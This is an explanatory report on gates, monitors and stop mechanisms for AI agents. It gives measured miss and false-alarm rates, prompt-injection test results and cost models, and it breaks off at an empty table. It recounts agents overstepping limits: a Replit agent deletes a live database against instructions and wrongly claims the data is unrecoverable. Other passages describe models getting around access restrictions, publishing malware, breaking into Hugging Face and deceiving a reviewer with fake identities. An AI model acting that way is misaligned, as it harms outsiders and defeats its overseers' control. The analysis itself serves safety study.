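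In Anthropic's tests, the first of the two stages alone stopped 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite their history.

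OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its programming agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within a sandbox, and the reviewer judged the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of those and stopped to ask the user about the other 3, whereas manual approval would have meant 720 prompts.

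*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode from April 2026, found much worse results. It used 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the target or the acceptable risk vague. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 36.8% of them were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check by the model. An agent could therefore use an edit to do something the gate might have stopped if the agent had used a command.

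| Gate | Who measured it, and when | Test | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Anthropic, by March 2026 | 52 real actions beyond the user's wishes; 10,000 ordinary calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | Anthropic, by March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | None measured |
| Auto mode | Anthropic, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% | None reported |
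| Auto-review | Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI, April 2026 | Synthetic actions beyond the user's wishes; real requests that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Auto mode | *Measuring the Permission Gate*, April 2026 | Actions on deliberately vague requests | 81.0% overall; 70.3% where the model judged | 31.9% where the model judged |

These figures can all be right, because the tests differ in difficulty. An operator whose staff give vague instructions should expect results closer to the last row than a developer's averages suggest. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only dangerous actions that somebody noticed. The 0.9% for Auto-review probably includes some correct refusals, since users sometimes approve actions they shouldn't.

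Gates miss some harmful actions because they lack information. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 pairs of tasks in which the agent ran a project's own tool. In one task of each pair, the tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. In the other, the same command ran a harmless version of the tool, so a reviewer that sees only the command can't tell the two tasks apart.

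Without any gate, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Auto mode, with a substitute model as its judge, reduced this to 62.7%. A stricter reviewer that read the whole conversation reduced it to 17.6%, but also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, had the best results. It runs each command in a sandbox, shows the reviewer what changed, and rolls back whatever the reviewer refuses. Caper reduced harm to 7.8% and blocked only 1.0% of the twins.

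This is strong evidence for trial runs, though only where the effects stay inside the sandbox.

### When the agent makes fewer mistakes

An agent can act as its own gate by asking the user before it does anything consequential. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has sections on these confirmations and on avoiding accidental destruction of data. Newer models have improved quickly on a related measure, whether an agent stays within the task it has permission to do. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

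A gate has less to catch when the agent is better. According to the developer site Tenten, OpenAI's internal computer-use test found unintended behaviour in 22.0% of cases with an older model, Sol, and 2.4% with a newer one, Astra. Adding a gate called Auto-review lowered these figures to 4.3% and 1.8%. If this second-hand report is accurate, the gate prevented about 18 incidents per 100 cases with Sol but fewer than one with Astra. It also prevented a smaller share of the incidents with Astra, 25% compared with 80% for Sol, perhaps because a better agent's mistakes are harder to recognize.

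Prompt injection shows the same pattern. In tests that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack the latest Claude models with auto mode on, and none succeeded. Without auto mode, the average success rate was only 0.09%. Auto-review made a larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%.

These tests cover particular situations, so they don't measure the rate of harmful actions in ordinary work. But they suggest that an operator should measure a gate again after changing the agent, because the same gate will then stop a different mix of actions.

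### Blocking what cannot be undone

The gates described so far are meant to detect whether an action is wrong. A gate can instead check whether anyone could reverse the action. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) tested this idea on agents that handle customer requests.

Before each call that would change something, POLAR searches a handwritten catalogue for steps that would reverse it. Each step u gets a score φ(u) between 0 and 1:

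- An exact reversal scores w, the catalogue author's confidence in the entry.
- A reversal that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds at present, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensating step scores w × (1 − l), where l stands for what remains lost, such as a cancellation fee.
- An irreversible effect, or one that reaches an outsider, scores 0.

The score for a whole sequence π is that of its weakest step:

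φ(π) = min φ(u) over all steps u in π

POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. A compensating step with w = 0.95 and l = 0.10 scores 0.855 and passes. If l were 0.20, the step would score 0.76, and POLAR would block the call even if every other step were perfect. Because the sequence's score is its lowest step score, losses don't add up, and five steps with equally low scores get the same result as one.

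Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. For each combination of model, domain and safeguard, they attempted 50 tasks three times each, for a total of 150 runs. The table shows how the average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when they added POLAR.

| Model | Airline reward without POLAR | Change, airline | Change, retail | Change, telecom |
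|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 | +0.111 | −0.100 | +0.038 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | +0.182 | +0.029 | +0.053 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 | +0.110 | −0.033 | −0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 | +0.109 | −0.026 | 0.000 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 | −0.073 | −0.242 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 | −0.119 | −0.209 | −0.060 |

POLAR improved results in 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, while the two stronger ones did worse. Retail results got worse for five of the six models.

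The retail losses came from blocking actions that customers wanted. POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges because they have effects outside the shop's system, but a customer who asks to return a jacket wants that effect. A gate that checks only whether an action can be reversed, and not whether the customer wants it, will block many legitimate requests.

The search for reversals may contribute little even to the airline gains. Kang and colleagues also tested a version that accepted only exact reversals. The airline catalogue contains none, so this version blocked almost every change. It raised Qwen3-8B's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same series of tests. Preventing a weak agent from changing the wrong bookings may be enough to explain the improvement.

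The share of decisions that pass also depends on the threshold. Among logged airline decisions for which POLAR had at least one candidate reversal, all passed at a threshold of 0.50, 36.6% at 0.80 and 17.6% at 0.85. Kang and colleagues did not measure how the reward would change at these other thresholds.

Task reward doesn't measure prevented harm. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless, so POLAR's miss and false-alarm rates are unknown. Technical errors also removed more than half the runs in some combinations. The experiment shows that a reversibility gate can cause many tasks to fail, but not how much it improves safety.

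### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested their gate on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, instead of on live agents. They worked out which calls would have required approval under different rules. Of these runs, 1,209 were harmless and 949 contained a prompt injection.

The attack reached its goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of those they could link the success to a particular action. They compared three rules:

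| Rule | Attack actions gated, of 29 | Approval requests in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every action that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The session guard is stricter about outgoing data once the agent has read something. It gated eleven more attack actions than the read/write rule, but it also required nine more approval requests.

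All eleven depend on how the rules classify a visit to a web page. The read/write rule counts a visit as a read, so the visit goes ahead without a question. The session guard counts it as a possible disclosure, because the agent can put private data in the address it requests. When Waghmare and Sufi reclassified web visits as ordinary reads, the session guard's count fell back to 18. The result therefore supports gating web requests after an agent has seen private data, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the system.

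The small increase in requests also depends on the tasks. All of the extra requests came from 21 harmless runs in a simulated workplace chat, where the number rose from 34 to 47. The number fell slightly in a set of office tasks and stayed the same everywhere else. An agent that researches topics on the web all day would trigger the guard far more often.

Even when a gate requests approval in the right place, it stops an attack only if the user refuses, and a replay can't show what she would have done or how the agent would have continued. Either rule would have burdened users considerably. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request under the session guard, and 118 under the read/write rule.

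### When a gate pays for itself

A gate is worth using when the losses it prevents exceed what it costs. Let p be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, c the share of harmful actions that the gate catches, and L the loss avoided by each catch. On the cost side, let R be the cost of checking one action, f the false-alarm rate, and F the cost of one false alarm. Per action, the gate prevents an average loss of pcL, so it pays when

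p · c · L > R + (1 − p) · f · F

The invented rates from the beginning of this section are p = 0.0005, c = 0.9 and f = 0.01. Suppose an automatic check costs a tenth of a cent and each false alarm takes up $2 of somebody's time. The right-hand side is then about 2.1 cents per action, nearly all of it from false alarms. The gate saves money if the average harmful action would cost more than about $47.

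Having a person read every action is much more expensive. If each reading costs $1, and the reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions and raises no false alarms, the review saves money only if a harmful action costs more than $2,200. If she catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, that threshold rises to about $14,700.

False alarms can cost much less than $2. Anthropic says that a false alarm in auto mode usually leads to one retry, because the agent learns why the gate refused and looks for another way. But retries also give harmful actions more chances to get through. If an agent proposed the same harmful action three times in different words, and the gate had an independent 10% chance of missing each attempt, the chance of at least one getting through would be 27%. Auto mode limits this risk by turning to the user after three refusals in a row.

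Undo changes the calculation through L. Let H be the harm if nobody corrects the mistake, u the probability that someone notices and undoes it in time, and C the cost of doing so. Without a gate, the average loss from a harmful action is

L = u · C + (1 − u) · H

Suppose H is $1,000 and C is $5. If a snapshot allows recovery 99% of the time (u = 0.99), L is about $15, and the $47 gate isn't worth its cost. For an email that can't be unsent, u is zero and L is the full $1,000, about twenty times the cost of the same gate. The gate breaks even at u ≈ 96%.

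That standard is hard to meet, because u covers noticing the mistake as well as having a snapshot. In Wu and colleagues' tests, one system showed the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and let it reverse them. The agent reversed changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but 35.3% of the 102 still ended in harm. An operator with snapshots but no reliable way to detect mistakes may still need a gate for file changes.

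Reserving the gate for actions that can't be undone also cuts false alarms. In the sample behind *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, about 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, or about 80 in 10,000. Suppose all five harmful actions are among those 80. A gate that checks only them still catches 4.5 on average, but raises less than one false alarm instead of 100. A person could read all 80 for $80, and would be more likely to read them carefully with so few requests. If only two of the five are among the 80, the gate never checks the other three, and undoing them is the only protection.

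Sandboxes similarly reduce the number of checks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that letting commands run without approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%.

The inputs to the rule are hard to estimate. A few very large losses can dominate L, and a company that has never had one will probably set L too low. An average also gives too little weight to a loss that would bankrupt the company. Attackers can raise p by concentrating on whatever goes unchecked. If the support agent sends one customer's medical details to another, the first customer bears most of the harm, so a company that counts only its own losses will check less than that customer would want.

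## How much time was there to intervene in recorded failures?

Whether a gate is worth adding depends partly on how likely someone is to notice a mistake and undo it in time. Published incidents show how long people had to act and why they often acted late, but they aren't enough to estimate that probability. Most of the timings below come from the organisation whose system caused the incident.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

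On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a software failure. No AI was involved. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) 2013 order against the company, Knight had installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, customers' orders triggered an old function that kept sending orders to the market after the customers had received all their shares. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

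Knight could not withdraw a completed trade, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only a handful of stocks. There was still time to intervene because the loss grew trade by trade. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could block an order. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. At the average rate those positions grew, an enforced limit would have stopped the orders after roughly one second.

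Staff also had a warning before the first trade. At about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems began sending automatic emails that mentioned the fault. They sent 97, but nobody treated them as alerts. Knight had no verified backup, so staff had to improvise once trading began. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function there too.

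US law already required a gate. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011, a year before the loss. The rule requires them to check orders before sending them to an exchange and to block those that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes. Knight's gate evidently did not work despite this requirement, and the firm paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule.

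### A deletion that the agent called permanent

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a programming agent from Replit. He had told it to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Neither Lemkin nor Replit published a minute-by-minute timeline, but once a deletion command runs, there is little or no time to stop it.

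Lemkin reported that the agent told him it could not restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have started to rebuild the records by hand, or waited until the saved copy expired.

An operator should therefore check the storage system to see whether recovery is possible, and preferably test it. The agent's answer is only a prediction, and here it was wrong. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was separating development databases from live ones. An agent working on a development copy can still delete everything in it, but customers' data is safe until someone releases the changes.

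### One post and one package

When the irreversible act is a single publication, the time to intervene comes mostly before it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to report its results only in Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those. It spent about an hour getting around its access restrictions before it posted.

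OpenAI says it closed the post quickly, but the exact time is not published. Other participants had already read it, and six later record entries cite it. One came from another AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The harm was slight because the post contained a useful training method. If it had contained a password, closing it would have been just as ineffective.

A monitor had an hour to detect the attempts, though each might have looked harmless alone. OpenAI has since added one that follows the whole session and can pause it. The company reports that its new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions when it replayed a small set of earlier cases, but it gives no rate. Like runtime assurance, the monitor watches an agent move towards a harmful act and intervenes before the agent commits it.

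A software package published by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 did more damage. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model was taking a security test that had an internet connection because of a misconfiguration. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it, one every four minutes on average. One of them belonged to a security company. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to enter more of its systems.

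PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, which prevented new installations but did not help the systems that had already run it. Anthropic didn't know about the incident until it reviewed old test records on 23 and 24 July 2026, and it told the affected organisations on 27 July. The upload date has not been published (AI Incident Database, 2026), so outsiders cannot calculate how long the security company was exposed without knowing it.

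The model showed signs of trouble before the upload. It tried several times to get a phone number and an email address so that it could register an account. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. A monitor reading that reasoning could have paused the run. Anthropic's July report attributed the upload to the model's mistaken belief, but noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the company later regretted relying so heavily on what the model had said about its beliefs.

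### Two weeks of warning at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to solve cybersecurity tests. The intrusion took thousands of actions over several days, so people had many chances to stop it. The times below come from OpenAI's technical report, except the time of the last action, which comes from Hugging Face's timeline as summarized in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

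| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff trace it to a test but advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage. OpenAI takes the affected service offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first confidential data from Hugging Face. |
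| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server. |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The last recorded action takes place, after Hugging Face has cut off network access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who caused it. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the test runs. |
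| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion. |

OpenAI had two weeks between the first alert in the table and the first loss of confidential data at Hugging Face (see also Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Detection worked on 27 June, but the people who received the alert decided not to stop the run. An internal team had already noticed forbidden internet access around 26 May. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

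At Hugging Face, nearly 58 hours passed between the first loss of confidential data and the last recorded action. Several of its security tools produced signals during that time, but nobody combined them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The first two days of the intrusion fell on a weekend, so the company probably detected it on Monday 13 July, though it has not published the hour. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day.

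The agents worked too fast for anyone to approve each step. noze counts about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, including 7,677 on 11 July. A reviewer spending a minute on each would have needed about 293 hours. But one correct decision would have been enough to stop the whole campaign, so a long intrusion can be easier to interrupt than a single email.

But individual steps were quick. Agents uploaded a file to Hugging Face at 04:35 on 11 July and received confidential data three minutes later. By 05:04 they had shared working credentials with other agents. Changing those credentials could still have limited the damage. According to OpenAI's report, agents found a key to Hugging Face's code repositories at 19:32 that evening and downloaded source code at 00:50 on 13 July. Hugging Face would have had more than 29 hours to revoke the key if it had known of the theft.

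After the third alert in the table, on 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. Two hours and forty minutes after the alert, agents stole further credentials, which they used to read 956 of the company's stored secrets. The alert came early enough to prevent this, but the time available has to cover decision and cancellation as well as detection.

Hugging Face rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and found no sign of tampering with its public models, but it could not make the disclosed information private again. Agents had downloaded four private code repositories. In a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the security tests. OpenAI's report adds that agents placed parts of the private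 data on public pages, where strangers could in principle have copied them.

Outside researchers reviewed only part of this timeline. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, but the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The decision of 27 June and the response of 19 July fall outside those dates, so the account of them is OpenAI's own.

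Another case went unnoticed for much longer. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June 2026, and the company learned of it in August, at least six weeks and possibly more than ten weeks later. A stop button is of little use after such a delay, and the operator can only investigate what happened and notify the people affected.

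### When a stranger is the gate

A few days after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which it deliberately gave agents internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of these. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project.

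The proposal was a *pull request*, which under the project's ordinary procedure changes nothing until a maintainer accepts it, so the maintainer's decision was the commit point. Sinan Can Demir, a student, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent argued with him under two invented identities, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected the pull request.

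AISI dates the agents' actions to between 25 and 28 July but does not give the time between the proposal and the refusal. Its security tool raised an alert on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the run within minutes and ended all the runs within an hour. The response was fast, but the agents may already have been acting against outsiders for up to three days. A pull request can wait that long without doing harm, so two people who had never heard of the exercise had time to examine it.

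The agent also sent messages and files to real people, and nothing stopped their delivery. AISI found no real-world harm from them, but it could not withdraw what people had already read. Carrier Management (2026) reports that GitHub suspended the fake accounts. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A busier maintainer might have accepted the change, and an operator has no right to rely on strangers to check its agents' work.

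### What a stop button presupposes

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The people overseeing a system must be able to intervene or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, and the system must then "come to a halt in a safe state". This works only if someone notices the problem in time to stop it and the system can reach a safe state.

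The cases differ widely in how much a stop could have achieved:

| Case | Notice before the first effect | From first effect to containment | What nobody could restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | About 1.5 hours | About 45 minutes | Most of the money lost on completed trades |
| Replit deletion | Not published | Not published | Apparently nothing, since the rollback worked |
| OpenAI's GitHub post | About an hour of attempts | Not published | The secrecy of the method |
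| Anthropic's package | Not published | About an hour for the package; not published for the stolen credentials | The secrecy of data taken from systems that ran it |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Two weeks | About 58 hours | The secrecy of private code and data |
| AISI's runs | Not published | Up to about three days | Messages that people had already read |

If Knight's losses accumulated steadily, a stop after five minutes would have prevented most of them. At Hugging Face, a stop on 11 July would have kept the source code private. In Lemkin's case, a stop after the deletion would have saved nothing, so he needed the rollback. Stopping Mythos 5 after the upload would have prevented it from using the stolen credentials but wouldn't have removed the package from PyPI.

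The safe state needs as much preparation as the stop button, as the half-finished migration of customer accounts shows. Knight's staff had a similar problem when they needed to know which software to switch off and chose the wrong servers. Article 14 leaves the designer to work out what a safe halt is for each system.

The same article also says that, for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act allows exceptions for some police and border work. Because the action can't go ahead without the confirmations, this requirement doesn't depend on anyone reacting in time. That makes it a better model for irreversible actions than the stop button, although requiring two people to approve every email would be impractical.

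None of this was binding when the incidents happened. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, *The National Law Review* reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Most of the agents described here were taking cybersecurity tests, which would probably fall outside the high-risk category even then.

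### Which failures become public

These cases are not a representative sample of agents' mistakes, because someone had to notice each one, consider it serious and decide to publish it. A campaign that lasts for days leaves thousands of log entries and is fairly likely to be discovered. When an agent sends one customer's details to another, the recipient may be the only person who notices, and nobody writes a technical report. The public record therefore probably overstates how often people have hours or days to intervene.

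Successful interventions are also easy to miss. If a gate stops a bad payment, or a user restores a file within a minute, people usually have no reason to report it. Most of the 2026 cases also come from tests in which the developers had switched off some of the safeguards they use in their products. These tests show what the agents can do, but customers' agents may behave differently.

The rates in the two reviews are hard to compare. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model entered a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. But AISI also counted less serious actions, and it had allowed internet access in a single difficult exercise, whereas Anthropic's figure covers a much broader set of tests. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautions in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review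 Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic started its search only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. The two affected organisations it managed to reach in July had not detected anything. By September, Anthropic had raised its count from three incidents to four. Companies that have not searched their records may have similar cases they don't know about.

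## Does the record of vehicle assurance carry over to AI agents?

In several of those incidents, people had hours or days to act and used little of that time. Backup systems in fighter aircraft have done better with much less time, repeatedly taking over from pilots who were seconds from crashing. Several proposals for making AI safe borrow from this kind of system, so it matters how much of the evidence applies to agents.

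### Twelve pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in service on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes one case in which it saved a pilot. A student pilot lost consciousness when a turn at more than 8 G drained the blood from his brain. His F-16 fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds and was less than four seconds from hitting the ground. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft upright, pulled it into a 5 G climb and levelled it off.

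Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares the path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it first prompts the pilot to pull away. If the pilot doesn't react, it flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Because preventing collisions comes last, the system waits until almost the last moment to act, which keeps false alarms rare but leaves little room for error. The pilot can also override it, according to Defence Blog.

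Before the system entered service, the Air Force Research Laboratory tested it on 103 flights, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If each recovery had the same independent chance of failing, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560, at 95% confidence. That rate would be very good for a system that takes over only when the aircraft is about to crash, but alarming for one that flew the aircraft all the time.

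The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. In about 2016, the Air Force expected it to save 10 lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s. Official sources consistently attribute 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into the ground, but they give different figures for its share of F-16 losses. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, puts it at 26%, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional Report Commends AFRL for Life Saving Collision Avoidance Technology* puts it at roughly half.

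A count of saves does not include the hours flown, and the same omission mattered earlier in the system's history. The system was working by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme on the basis of accident data. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed the programme in 2003, found the earlier analysis unusable because it did not account for hours flown. After adding them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated.

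The count of 12 pilots has no denominator either. It leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent and any unnecessary recoveries, so it doesn't give a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. The laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these fatal crashes, but this appears to be an estimate rather than a rate observed in service.

Auto GCAS can also fail along with the aircraft's other systems. An F-16 crashed in South Korea after losing part of its electrical power 11 seconds after take-off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Essential systems, including Auto GCAS, began to fail within 30 seconds. In December 2023, another F-16 crashed off South Korea in poor weather after its satellite and inertial navigation failed and its backup instruments also proved unreliable, as reported in the magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea*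 (2024). Auto GCAS needs accurate position data, so a fault of this kind could remove its protection when the pilot most needs it.

Preventing mid-air collisions has been harder. In 2017, the laboratory successfully flight-tested software that avoids both the ground and other aircraft, but to enter service it still needed a fast, encrypted data link for aircraft to share their positions. The original system needs only a map, because the ground doesn't move. Most things an office agent deals with, such as customers and banks, are more like other aircraft, because the agent can't look up what they will do next.

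### Proofs, demonstrations and test flights

The rest of the evidence from aviation comes from outside regular service. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, extended their machine-checked proofs to three kinds of drone flight. In one, two drones fly towards each other, perhaps along a street between tall buildings. The backup accelerates the protected drone sideways, and it has to take over when the gap between the two falls to

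D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

D is the required separation, V is the top speed of each drone, A is the sideways acceleration and τ is the longest interval between checks. The square root term is the time the drone needs to move sideways by D. With a separation of 10 m, a top speed of 15 m/s, an acceleration of 5 m/s² and half a second between checks, the backup has to take over at 85 m.

Like their proof for the braking car, this one assumes very little about the primary controller. However, its model assumes that the other drone will fly straight on. If the other drone dodged to the same side, the two could still collide. Slagel and colleagues also do not address the difficulties of deploying such a system in industry.

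NASA and ASTM, a body that issues technical standards, have both published guidance on runtime assurance. ASTM's standard F3269 describes how to keep a complex aircraft function within safe bounds by adding monitors and trusted recovery functions. It gives manufacturers and regulators a common design to work from, but a manufacturer that follows it still has to show how reliable its own system is.

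DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded demonstrations of this design with learned components in its Assured Autonomy programme. In one, which Darren Cofer and colleagues described in 2020, a neural network steered a taxiing aircraft. A safety architecture based on F3269 kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network. However, mistakes are easier to recover from when taxiing than in flight, because an aircraft on the ground can stop.

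Learned controllers have also flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses for experiments. In September 2023, they flew it in close engagements against an F-16 with a human pilot. MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack*, a commercial blog post, reports that the safety pilots on board never had to disengage them. If so, the flights are encouraging evidence about the learned controllers, but they did not test the backup.

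Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* describes a related project that aims to use AI to steer fighters away from missiles, much as Auto GCAS steers them away from the ground. This would reverse the roles, with the AI doing the rescuing. The record of Auto GCAS would offer little reassurance about such a system, because its recoveries used a fixed manoeuvre that engineers had tested in advance.

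Of these systems, only Auto GCAS has been in service for years, and its primary controller is a person. The cases with learned controllers are demonstrations, as were the racing car's eight recoveries. So even for vehicles, there is little evidence that runtime assurance can make a learned controller safe in everyday use.

### A backup for when the model is wrong

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of designs for AI systems in general. Each design has a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier has to prove that the AI meets the specification, or at least put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Such a proof is only as reliable as the model, so the paper also suggests monitoring the AI in use for signs that the model is inaccurate.

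Dalrymple and colleagues point out that disabling the AI, the simplest response to such signs, wouldn't be safe if it were controlling a moving car. They therefore ask for a trustworthy backup, suited to the domain, that can bring the system to a safe state.

In their example, a self-driving car follows a full set of driving rules in the situations that its engineers have modelled. Outside those situations, it has to follow only a smaller core of safety rules, and its backup assumes less about the surroundings. A car that runs into unexpected fog might give up on reaching its destination and try only to stop without hitting anything. A car can have several levels of backup, each with less to achieve than the one before.

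For the support agent, the smaller core might be to send nothing more and to finish or reverse any half-done change. This is a sensible backup, but it covers only what the agent has yet to do. Suppose the model treats an email address as one customer's, when it forwards every message to a public forum. The monitor may detect this from the first reply, but the email is already public by then.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. One of their formulas shows why a short period helps. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model will really be safe for n steps with a probability of at least

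(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Short periods therefore suit a system that can reach a safe mode at the end of each one. They help much less with an irreversible action, which takes only one step.

### Four domains and their margins

Dalrymple also wrote the original plan for a research programme at ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) centres on ARIA's gatekeeper, which is unrelated to the gatekeeper algorithm for robots. AI models would help experts build a mathematical model of one application and then search for a proof that an autonomous system stays within agreed limits. A formally verified program would check the proof.

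The plan names four possible areas for early demonstrations: balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials, and allocating radio capacity in 5G mobile networks. In each area, only some actions leave a margin.

| Domain | An action that leaves a margin | An action that leaves little or none |
|---|---|---|
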